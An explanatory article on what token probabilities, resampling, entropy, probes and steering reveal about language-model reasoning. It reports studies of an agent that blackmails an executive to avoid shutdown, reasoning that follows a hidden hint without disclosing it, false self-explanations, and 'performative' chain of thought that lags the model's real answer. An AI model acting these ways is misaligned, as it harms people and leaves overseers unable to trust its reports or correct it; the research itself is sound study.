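The same base path contains a second false statement, which puts Mia Sara in a film she wasn't in. The outcome had already settled by then, though someone checking the answer's facts might blame that sentence. Even at its first mention, a name or number can have a high probability that hides earlier uncertainty if it follows from an earlier fact. In another of the paper's examples, a model that writes "The current year is 2021" will go on to name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, and her name may be almost certain by that point. Sampling new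 answers from the start avoids this problem.

Drawing new samples reveals uncertainty only if the model's output distribution was uncertain. For the recurring confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in chat models, the outcome distribution would favor the wrong answer from the first token, and there may be no token that changes the outcome.

### Sampling noise between the forks

The GPT-3.5 study concluded that generation was "considerably more chaotic than high confidence final answers might suggest". But 30 continuations give only a rough estimate of the outcome distribution. If the true share of an answer is 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so two neighboring positions with the same true share will often appear to differ by 10 points or more.

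Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the fluctuation is this kind of noise. They analyzed 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, sampling 200 continuations for each candidate. They resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes longer reasoning. The data totaled 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions, they increased the number of continuations to 1,000.

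With more continuations, most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving mostly flat or slowly drifting stretches separated by a few sharp changes. If the fluctuation is purely sampling noise, the disagreement between two independent sets of samples should shrink with the square root of the number of continuations, halving when there are four times as many. On the two questions with 1,000 continuations, the measured disagreement was within 2% of that prediction.

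This corrects the earlier picture of chaotic generation but doesn't refute it. The small ups and downs in a plot based on 30 continuations are mostly noise, so it would be a mistake to explain them token by token. The change at "Mia" is far larger than noise would produce. But the new study didn't reanalyze the GPT-3.5 data, and it covers only small models answering multiple-choice questions with fairly short continuations. Independent replication is also desirable because, according to the paper, an autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

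Because neighboring positions usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, an analyst can combine their samples. *Forking Fast* first looks for change points, then averages neighboring positions between those points, giving nearer positions more weight. For Llama, this table shows how many times as many continuations an analyst would need to match the smoothed estimate without smoothing.

| Continuations per candidate | Resampling at every token | Resampling at every fourth token |
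|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The savings are mainly in the stable stretches. Smoothing improved the estimates around forks where the distribution shifted by at least 10 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the minimum shift was 15 points, and at 20 points smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data. This is probably because placing a large change one token too early or too late makes the estimate for that token wrong by almost the full size of the change. With 30 continuations, increasing the spacing from 4 tokens to 16 also more than doubled the error around forks, and at 16 the method effectively missed the fork.

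A diagnosis depends on these positions. Smoothing helps locate the general area of a fork, but the analyst should then resample every token there with more continuations and read the unsmoothed shares. The method's uncertainty ranges can't replace this resampling, because ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time.

### Resampling whole sentences

Testing every token in a long reasoning trace takes a lot of compute, and a single token often has no meaning of its own. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead resample at the start of each sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences, and sampled 100 continuations at each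 sentence.

Many of the new sentences will say the same thing as the original. The method therefore counts only continuations that begin with a sentence T whose meaning differs from that of the original sentence S, as judged by the similarity of their embeddings:

importance(S) = KL[answers after a different sentence T ‖ answers after S]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two outcome distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps were the most important on average. Calculations and recalled facts were less important, and sentences that stated the final answer were the least important.

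An older method cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. Calculations matter most by that measure, because the model needs their results to answer. But if a plan has already determined a calculation, the model will nearly always carry it out, so the plan was the choice that mattered.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. As the model continues with its first method, the share of continuations that end correctly declines. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the change, because the model has not yet calculated anything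 that leads to 19.

Keeping only the new sentences that differ in meaning from the original can leave very little data. If only 5 of 100 differ, the estimate depends on those 5 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates are unreliable when fewer than about ten sentences differ, which is most likely when the original sentence is a calculation or restates the problem.

A model can also bring back an idea after the analyst removes it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning, count the attempts, and only then compare outcomes. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI agent learns from company emails that it will be shut down and can blackmail the responsible executive. All types of sentence seemed about equally important when they removed a sentence only once, but when they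 kept its idea out entirely, plans had the clearest effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the outcome very little.

The result also depends on the replacement text. In the same scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail and sentences taken from other models or other reasoning traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. A handwritten replacement can therefore make an important step look unimportant, because the model ignores or corrects it. The 5% cutoff in Forking Paths Analysis helps avoid this by testing only tokens the model was reasonably likely to write.

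Some outcomes have no forking token or sentence, so looking for one responsible token would be a mistake. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, then copied longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole text. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

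Resampling is needed to measure a sentence's effect on the answer, because a sentence can often appear alongside an answer without causing it. When Qwen3-8B evaluated job applicants, 99% of the responses containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had almost no effect because the reasoning before it had already determined the decision.

### How well entropy predicts influence

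Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it would help if entropy alone could identify the forks. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. About half the positions had entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly connecting words, such as "wait", "however" and "thus", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose". Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" without measuring whether replacing one changes the answer.

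The paper reports two experiments suggesting that high-entropy positions matter. In the first, lowering the temperature only at these positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at high-entropy positions did much less harm than raising it elsewhere, but that would be true even if no high-entropy token changed the course of the answer, because a higher temperature at a confident position can produce a wrong digit or a broken word. The second experiment trained models by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with training on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did better than with training on all tokens, by 7.7 and 11.0 points on two years' AIME problems. This shows that the high-entropy group contains the positions most useful for training, but not how many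 of them affect the outcome of a particular answer.

Information theory sets a limit on the relationship. The average influence of the choice at a position, measured as the KL divergence between the outcome distributions after and before it, cannot exceed the entropy there:

Σ p(w) · KL[o(t, w) ‖ o(t)] ≤ H(t)

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and lead to different answers, the entropy and the average influence are both 0.69 nats. If the two tokens are synonyms, the entropy is still 0.69 nats but the influence is zero. The average influence can't exceed the entropy, so it must be low when the entropy is low, though a rare token can still have a large effect when it occurs.

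Most of the entropy in a long solution can't be uncertainty about the answer. By Wang and colleagues' figures, a 4,000-token solution has a total entropy of at least 0.2 × 0.672 × 4,000, or 538 nats. An AIME answer is one of a thousand integers, so its entropy is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the average influences of all the positions can't add up to more than that. At most 1.3% of the solution's entropy is therefore uncertainty about the final answer, and the rest is about wording, order and different routes to the same result.

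Studies of what high-entropy tokens do found a similar imbalance. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens used to plan a solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the others only varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a high-entropy position where choosing "company" or "company's" leads to nearly the same text. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches at uncertain positions, excludes a list of spaces, brackets and formatting symbols from branching because the alternatives there rarely differ in meaning.

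Which kinds of tokens turn up also depends on how researchers select them. When *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used model confidence to choose branching points in AIME solutions, the most common tokens at those points were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "+", not connecting words.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate uncertainty about connecting words from uncertainty about content. They put connectives and formatting tokens on a list, which they call the scaffold, and treat all other tokens as content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

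H = H(s) + s · H(scaffold) + (1 − s) · H(content)

H(s) is the uncertainty about which of the two kinds comes next, and the other terms are the uncertainty within each kind. Suppose that at one position a connective may or may not come next, but the content is nearly certain, and that at another position two numbers are equally likely.

| | Start of a new step | Middle of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
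| Probability of a scaffold token (s) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Entropy within the scaffold (nats) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Entropy within the content (nats) | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 0.80 |

The first position has higher total entropy, but the result could change at the second. In general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the scaffold drove the high entropy at 19% to 24% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. The share was 26% to 41% in models with further training on mathematics or on another model's reasoning.

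Ignoring all connectives would be a mistake, though, because the choice between "So" and "Wait" can determine what the model does next. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it. This is evidence that the connective influences the next step, but that influence may not extend to the final answer.

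They also tested whether token scores identify the parts of a solution that the model needs, by keeping only the highest-scoring tokens and having the model answer from those. Between a quarter and a half of the resulting accuracy came from places where the solution had already stated its answer. After they removed those statements, no scoring method did better than keeping a random continuous block of text. This is a poor result for entropy and surprisal as measures of importance, but it isn't a direct test of forks, because keeping scattered tokens also makes a text harder to read.

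Entropy is still useful for deciding where to resample. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* uses it to choose candidate positions, then substitutes other tokens and samples continuations to see which positions change the result. For a single strange answer, a binary search may take less computation. The analyst samples 100 continuations from the middle of the answer and checks whether the strange outcome is about as common there as it is near the end. If so, the change happened earlier; otherwise, it happened later. The analyst then repeats the test in that half. In a 1,000-token answer, about ten rounds narrow the search to one token with 1,000 continuations, compared with at least 30,000 for a full Forking Paths Analysis. With 100 continuations at each point, the difference between the strange outcome's shares at two points has a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points, so only changes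 of about 20 points or more are clear. The search finds only one fork even if there are several, and if the share rises gradually, the token it ends on has no special importance.

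## What token probabilities show about a model's reasoning

Resampling can show that an answer depended on a token, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that token the probability it had. It is tempting to read the explanation off the number. If a model writes "1974" with a probability of 0.3, the obvious conclusion is that it wasn't sure of the year. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The token was unlikely.
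2. Its probability measures how strongly the model believes what it is writing.
3. That belief guided the computation that produced the token.

An analyst can check the first premise by comparing surprisal with entropy and by rescoring the text on a trusted copy of the model. Checking the other two premises requires evidence other than token probabilities.

### Probability and belief

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities of token sequences, which a language model provides, from the probabilities of states of the world, which a scientist usually wants. For example, if "1974" has a probability of 0.3, the other 0.7 might belong to different years, or to "the", as in "the spring of 1974", which makes the same claim. To get the second kind of probability from the first, the paper's method groups complete continuations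 by meaning and keeps a separate category for those that express none of the states in question.

Even after grouping, the total is only the probability that the model will make a claim in this context. Suppose a user asks for a dialogue in which a flat-earther explains the horizon. After "The Earth is", the model might give "flat" a probability of 0.98 (an invented figure) because the word suits the character, and still answer every geography question correctly.

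Bigelow and colleagues interpret the certainty of a model's output as the model's degree of belief. This is easier to defend for the outcome distribution, which they use, than for a single token, because the distribution combines different wordings and different routes to an answer. This interpretation would still give the wrong result for the flat-earther.

The third premise is a claim about cause and effect inside the network, and Asvin G. and Lindsey tested a version of it in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They grouped the model's activations by the entropy of its next prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the activations contain readable information about the model's uncertainty. They then steered the model toward the average for low or high entropy by adding a chosen vector to its activations as it ran. The targets ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, but the entropy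 of the output moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. If this representation controlled the model's confidence, the output entropy should have moved about as far as the target. Evidently, a quantity can be present in the activations and have almost no effect on what the model writes.

### One distribution from different computations

Different computations can produce the same token probabilities, so even a correct measure of confidence wouldn't identify the computation behind it. To a good approximation, a token's logit is a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, and different contributions can have the same sum. In the physics question where GPT-3.5 wrote 9.8 m/s² instead of 8.9, suppose "8" and "9" had been exactly tied, and consider two hypothetical networks that could produce the tie. In the first, nothing favors either digit. In the second, one part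 retrieves the familiar value for gravity and adds 4 to the logit of "9", while another part does the arithmetic and adds 4 to the logit of "8". Both networks give each digit a probability of 0.5, with the same surprisal, margin and entropy. Removing the part that retrieves the familiar value changes nothing in the first network, but raises the probability of "8" to 0.98 in the second. "Unsure" is a poor description of the second network because separate parts of it strongly favor different answers.

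A model's hidden states (its activations at a given position) can also change without a matching change in surprisal. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) studied sentences whose opening invites a wrong reading, such as those where a verb first looks like the main verb but turns out to be a participle. In one sentence, the verb "lit" created this ambiguity. Comparing hidden states revealed it, but surprisal did not, because the next word, "by", didn't lead into the wrong reading. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) points to routine connectives such as "and" and "that", which are often easy to predict but open a new part of the sentence, where the hidden states follow a different course. GPT-2 is small and old, but this mismatch can occur in any model because surprisal depends on which word comes next, while the hidden state contains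 much more information.

### Choices made before the first token

If a model's topic is set before it starts writing, its confidence at a later token may reflect that earlier choice. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such choices with eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 from the chat and base versions of Llama. In all eight domains, including food, sports, philosophers and inventions, the chat model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's, and its answers covered fewer topics overall.

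The samples show that the topic was predictable from the prompt. They alone don't establish the paper's conclusion that the chat model commits to a topic before its first output token, because the topic would also be predictable if the model stored no choice but had a strong preference for one food whenever it reached the point of naming one.

A second experiment interfered with the choice. Each open prompt had a specific partner, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The researchers put the words "Haggis is" at the start of the answer to both prompts, and measured entropy from the 6th to the 300th token of the answer. In the chat model, entropy was higher in every domain when the prefill followed the open prompt, where the model would probably have picked another food. In the base model, the pattern was reversed, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a question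 that had been wide open. (One sentence in the paper gives the chat result the other way round, but the figure and the abstract agree on the direction described here.)

The model itself wrote "Haggis is" in response to the specific prompt, so poor style can't explain the difference in entropy. Two explanations remain. The model may have stored a different topic that the prefill contradicted, or the prefill may have raised entropy just because it was improbable after the open prompt, whether or not the model had stored a topic.

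### How surprising text lowers confidence

There is good evidence that improbable text does raise entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama a fixed context, added one token of varying probability, and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′). With s for the surprisal of the added token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (s − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the chat model in a conversation and for both the chat and base models on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in conversations, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

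The activations also represent how surprising the latest token was. Unlike the representation of entropy, this one affects the output. Steering toward the average activations for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward those for unsurprising tokens lowered it, by roughly as much as the target changed. The two steering tests weren't identical, since the researchers steered 40 layers at a lower strength for surprise and 17 at a higher strength for entropy, but the difference in results is still large. It remains unclear how the surprise representation changes the output, and what else changes it.

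A model's low confidence can result from something odd earlier in the text rather than from a lack of knowledge about what comes next. Suppose its answer contains a strange word, and entropy is unusually high throughout the following sentence. The analyst can replace the strange word with a likely one and recompute entropy for the rest of the text. If entropy falls even at names and numbers unrelated to the strange word, the model probably didn't lack knowledge of them.

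### Detecting a prefill when asked

The same study tested whether Llama could report that someone else had started its answer. A system prompt told the model there was a 50% chance of this and instructed it to answer the question, examine its own answer and give a verdict. Llama reliably detected short prefills on an unexpected topic in five of the eight domains, where it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

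To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Attention reads earlier tokens through stored vectors known as keys and values. The researchers left the answer alone and replaced only the keys and values for the user's question, in both directions:

- The model had received an open question and a prefill about haggis. With the vectors from "Describe haggis" in place of the originals, the probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.
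- The model had chosen its own topic without a prefill. With the vectors from a question about a different topic, it wrongly reported a prefill in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to start the patch. Starting at the first token of the answer worked in five.

This is better evidence of a stored topic than the 50 samples, because the verdict changed when the stored vectors no longer matched the answer. The patch also worked when it began only after the answer was complete, so the model made the comparison when it produced the verdict.

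The researchers then split the patch's effect in two. The part along the directions representing entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. Llama's reports of a prefill therefore didn't depend on the surprise signal that had raised its entropy. In one published transcript about a color, Llama's explanation for a correct verdict was that its first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than usual. The system prompt had suggested looking at style, and the patching results suggest that a topic mismatch can determine the verdict without any change in style. These results come from one older model and a handful of simple prompts.

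### Planning ahead and deciding along the way

Rhymed verse is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to fit a sound from the line before. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of planning. In forward planning, the activations at an early position represent a later word, and in backward planning, that representation shapes the words in between. The paper gives an example from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model compared a man's hunger to a starving rabbit. When researchers suppressed the activations that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the whole second line changed to suit a new ending, and the model called the hunger "a powerful habit".

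That work used a few examples from one closed model and a resource-intensive method. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. For most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all. Only the models that were worst at rhyming did clearly worse.

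A test for backward planning removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without steering, so the middle of the line was already leading up to the rhyme. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, patching just two attention heads (the units that move information between positions) recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

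Questions gave similar results. Steering the models from "eye" toward "heart" at the end of a question made them use "an" less and "a" more, before they reached the noun. This affects how to read a surprisal trace. Suppose "an" has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4, and "eye" has 0.97 after "an" (invented numbers). The choice between the two answers took place at the article, even though the article looks like a matter of grammar and the noun looks certain.

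Bigelow and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments with GPT-3.5. They found forks at unexpected tokens such as brackets, and suggested that models settle the outcome as each token is drawn rather than planning their final responses. In their comparison, a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" will usually go back to the intended story, whereas a language model might continue with a story about a hole.

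The two findings are compatible. A model that changes course after a wrong word may still have had a plan. It could have planned on "hotel" and revised the plan when "hole" appeared. Models also settle some answers early and others late. The studies used different models and tasks, and a rhyme or the topic of an essay may be easier to settle in advance than the result of a calculation.

Sampling many continuations from the same point in an output can show how far the text up to that point determined the answer. Apart from rounding differences, the activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so every continuation starts from the same activations. If 60 of 100 continuations end in one answer and 40 in another, no plan in those activations can have fixed the answer, and the tokens sampled later decided it. If all 100 end in the same answer, the text so far had all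 but determined it. The model might still have no stored plan, because a series of predictable tokens could lead to the same answer. Steering or patching the activations can test for a stored plan.

### Explanations of an odd word

Asking a model why it wrote an odd word seems to be the easiest way to investigate it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which the true cause of the odd word is known. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Each of 19 open models went through 10,100 trials, which paired 100 questions with 101 replacements, including the phrase "Mandela effect", the popular name for a shared false memory. Nobody asked the models about the change. Three of the 19 models also judged the answers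 by majority vote, and each answer could receive several labels.

| Reaction | Range across the 19 models |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word | 62–97% of judged answers |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3%, and under 0.1% overall |
| Rise in surprisal after a swap | 0.06–0.54 nats |

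When the models did comment on the word, they usually invented a plausible but false explanation. One claimed it had put in "scarf" to be playful. Another apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" A third suggested that "doormat" was a typo in the user's question.

Even the tiny number of correct reports may be an overcount. The judges counted as correct one answer in which the list of weekdays began with "Hammock" and the model called it a typo that "should be replaced with Sunday". The model proposed a correction but didn't say that anyone had changed the word.

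The size of the rise in surprisal had little relation to how often a model commented on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise, 0.54 nats, and commented on the word in 13% of its answers. Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest, 0.40 nats, but commented in only 3%. Qwen2.5-14B commented in 46%, although its surprisal rose by just 0.18 nats.

The size of the rise is uncertain because the baseline isn't matched. Cetoli compared the eight tokens after each swap with the average over an entire unaltered answer to the same question. The word after "the" is often a noun with many possible alternatives, so tokens there may be less predictable than average even without a swap. The altered answers also quickly became different texts, many of them incoherent. As Cetoli acknowledges, a better comparison would generate eight tokens from the same point with "the" left in place. The mismatch matters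 most for the smallest rises. The entropy figures, which rose by 0.16 to 0.92 nats, have the same problem and cover only the top 20 candidates.

The benchmark is also limited because it swaps only one word, uses no frontier models, and runs some models with quantized weights. The judges may share the biases of the models they assess. The program kept swapping the word while the models were commenting, which made the problem harder to describe, although it usually left a "the" in quotation marks unchanged. A model that doesn't mention a substitution unprompted might still detect one when asked, as Llama did with prefills.

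Models can sometimes answer direct questions about their own processing. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that disturbed a model's activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models (8 to 36 billion parameters) were at least about 80% accurate, and most reached 100%. For most of the models, a lower probability for the disturbed sentence didn't explain the result. But explaining an odd word is much harder than choosing between two options, because the model has to come up with the possible causes itself.

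A model's explanation for an odd word in its output is therefore weak evidence, because anyone reading the same text could have produced most of it by looking for a plausible story. The explanation can still suggest a test. If the explanation for "captain" is the pirate theme, removing the theme and rescoring the answer will show whether the theme mattered.

### Written reasoning that lags behind the answer

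Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a more direct record than an explanation after the fact. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared this record with the model's activations in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

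- A probe took the activations up to that point and estimated the probability of each option.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- A second language model looked only at the reasoning so far and reported an answer if the text had indicated one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from near the start, but the second model couldn't identify the answer until much later. In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before any reasoning, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

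The measure is how differently the probe's accuracy and the text-only reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means that the two rose together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard questions, R1's written reasoning kept pace with its activations more closely than GPT-OSS's did, so a hard question doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning will be informative.

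Signs of doubt in the text are only partly reliable. In 215 of R1's 522 answers to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout. These answers contained about 2.0 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The paper's abstract describes such moments as occurring "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe, but they were nearly half as frequent in the answers where the probe stayed confident as in the others. The researchers also found that neither the text nor the probe consistently changed first, and that the results depended on the settings of the analysis.

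A confident probe doesn't prove that the model's answer is final. In a question about Python, the probe rose to 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning text brought up the difference between Python versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Going over the options again can help when the first answer is wrong, but on average it added little on these questions. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens.

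Someone reading a surprisal trace therefore needs to measure uncertainty within the reasoning separately from uncertainty about the answer. Boppana and colleagues didn't compare their probe with token entropy, but an R1 answer like the one about the New World Order could have high entropy at every "maybe" and "wait" while the final choice was hardly in doubt. Forcing the model to answer at several points in its reasoning would check this and takes little compute. If the final choice already has a probability of 0.95 before the first "wait", the uncertainty at that word was probably about how to continue the text.

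### From a probability to a tested explanation

Token probabilities are still useful for forming hypotheses, because they identify specific positions in the output and the alternative tokens at each one. An error involving two actresses shows how an analyst could test such a hypothesis. When asked for an actress born on June 19, 1972, GPT-3.5 named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, instead of Robin Tunney.

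GPT-3.5's weights aren't public, so suppose an open model makes the same mistake, assigning "Mia" a probability of 0.35 and "Robin" 0.30. We would expect a near-tie like this if the model was matching the day and month but neglecting the year. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 100 continuations after "Mia" and 100 after "Robin" | 97 end in Mia Sara and 95 in Robin Tunney | The name determined the answer, which wasn't fixed before it |
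| Change the year in the question to 1967 and rescore | "Mia" rises only to 0.38 | The year had little effect on the name |
| Train a probe on other questions to predict the year from the activations just before the name | It is right 92% of the time | Information about the year had reached that position |
| Steer those activations from 1972 toward 1967 | "Mia" stays at 0.35 | The model apparently made little use of that information |
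| Patch in the activations from a question about March 3 | "Mia" falls to 0.01 | The day and month mattered |

The second test could have ruled out the hypothesis. If "Mia" had risen to 0.90, the year would have had a strong effect, and the analyst would have needed another explanation for the near-tie. The last test is a control. It shows that changing activations at this position can change the name. Without it, the failed steering might only mean that the analyst had picked the wrong layer.

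A failed attempt at steering is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. The probe's training text also matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama represents surprise and entropy in one set of directions when it processes its own answers and in a nearly unrelated set when it processes another model's. A probe trained on web pages could therefore fail on the model's own answers, so its training examples should come from the model under investigation.

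Users of a commercial service can't run probes or patches, but they can change the question and sample new answers. If the model neglects the year, as hypothesized, asking it to list each candidate's full date of birth before naming the actress should help. To test this, the analyst could sample 100 answers with that instruction and 100 with one of similar length that doesn't mention dates. If correct answers rose from 60 to 90 only in the first group, that would support the hypothesis. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that writing more before answering was enough.
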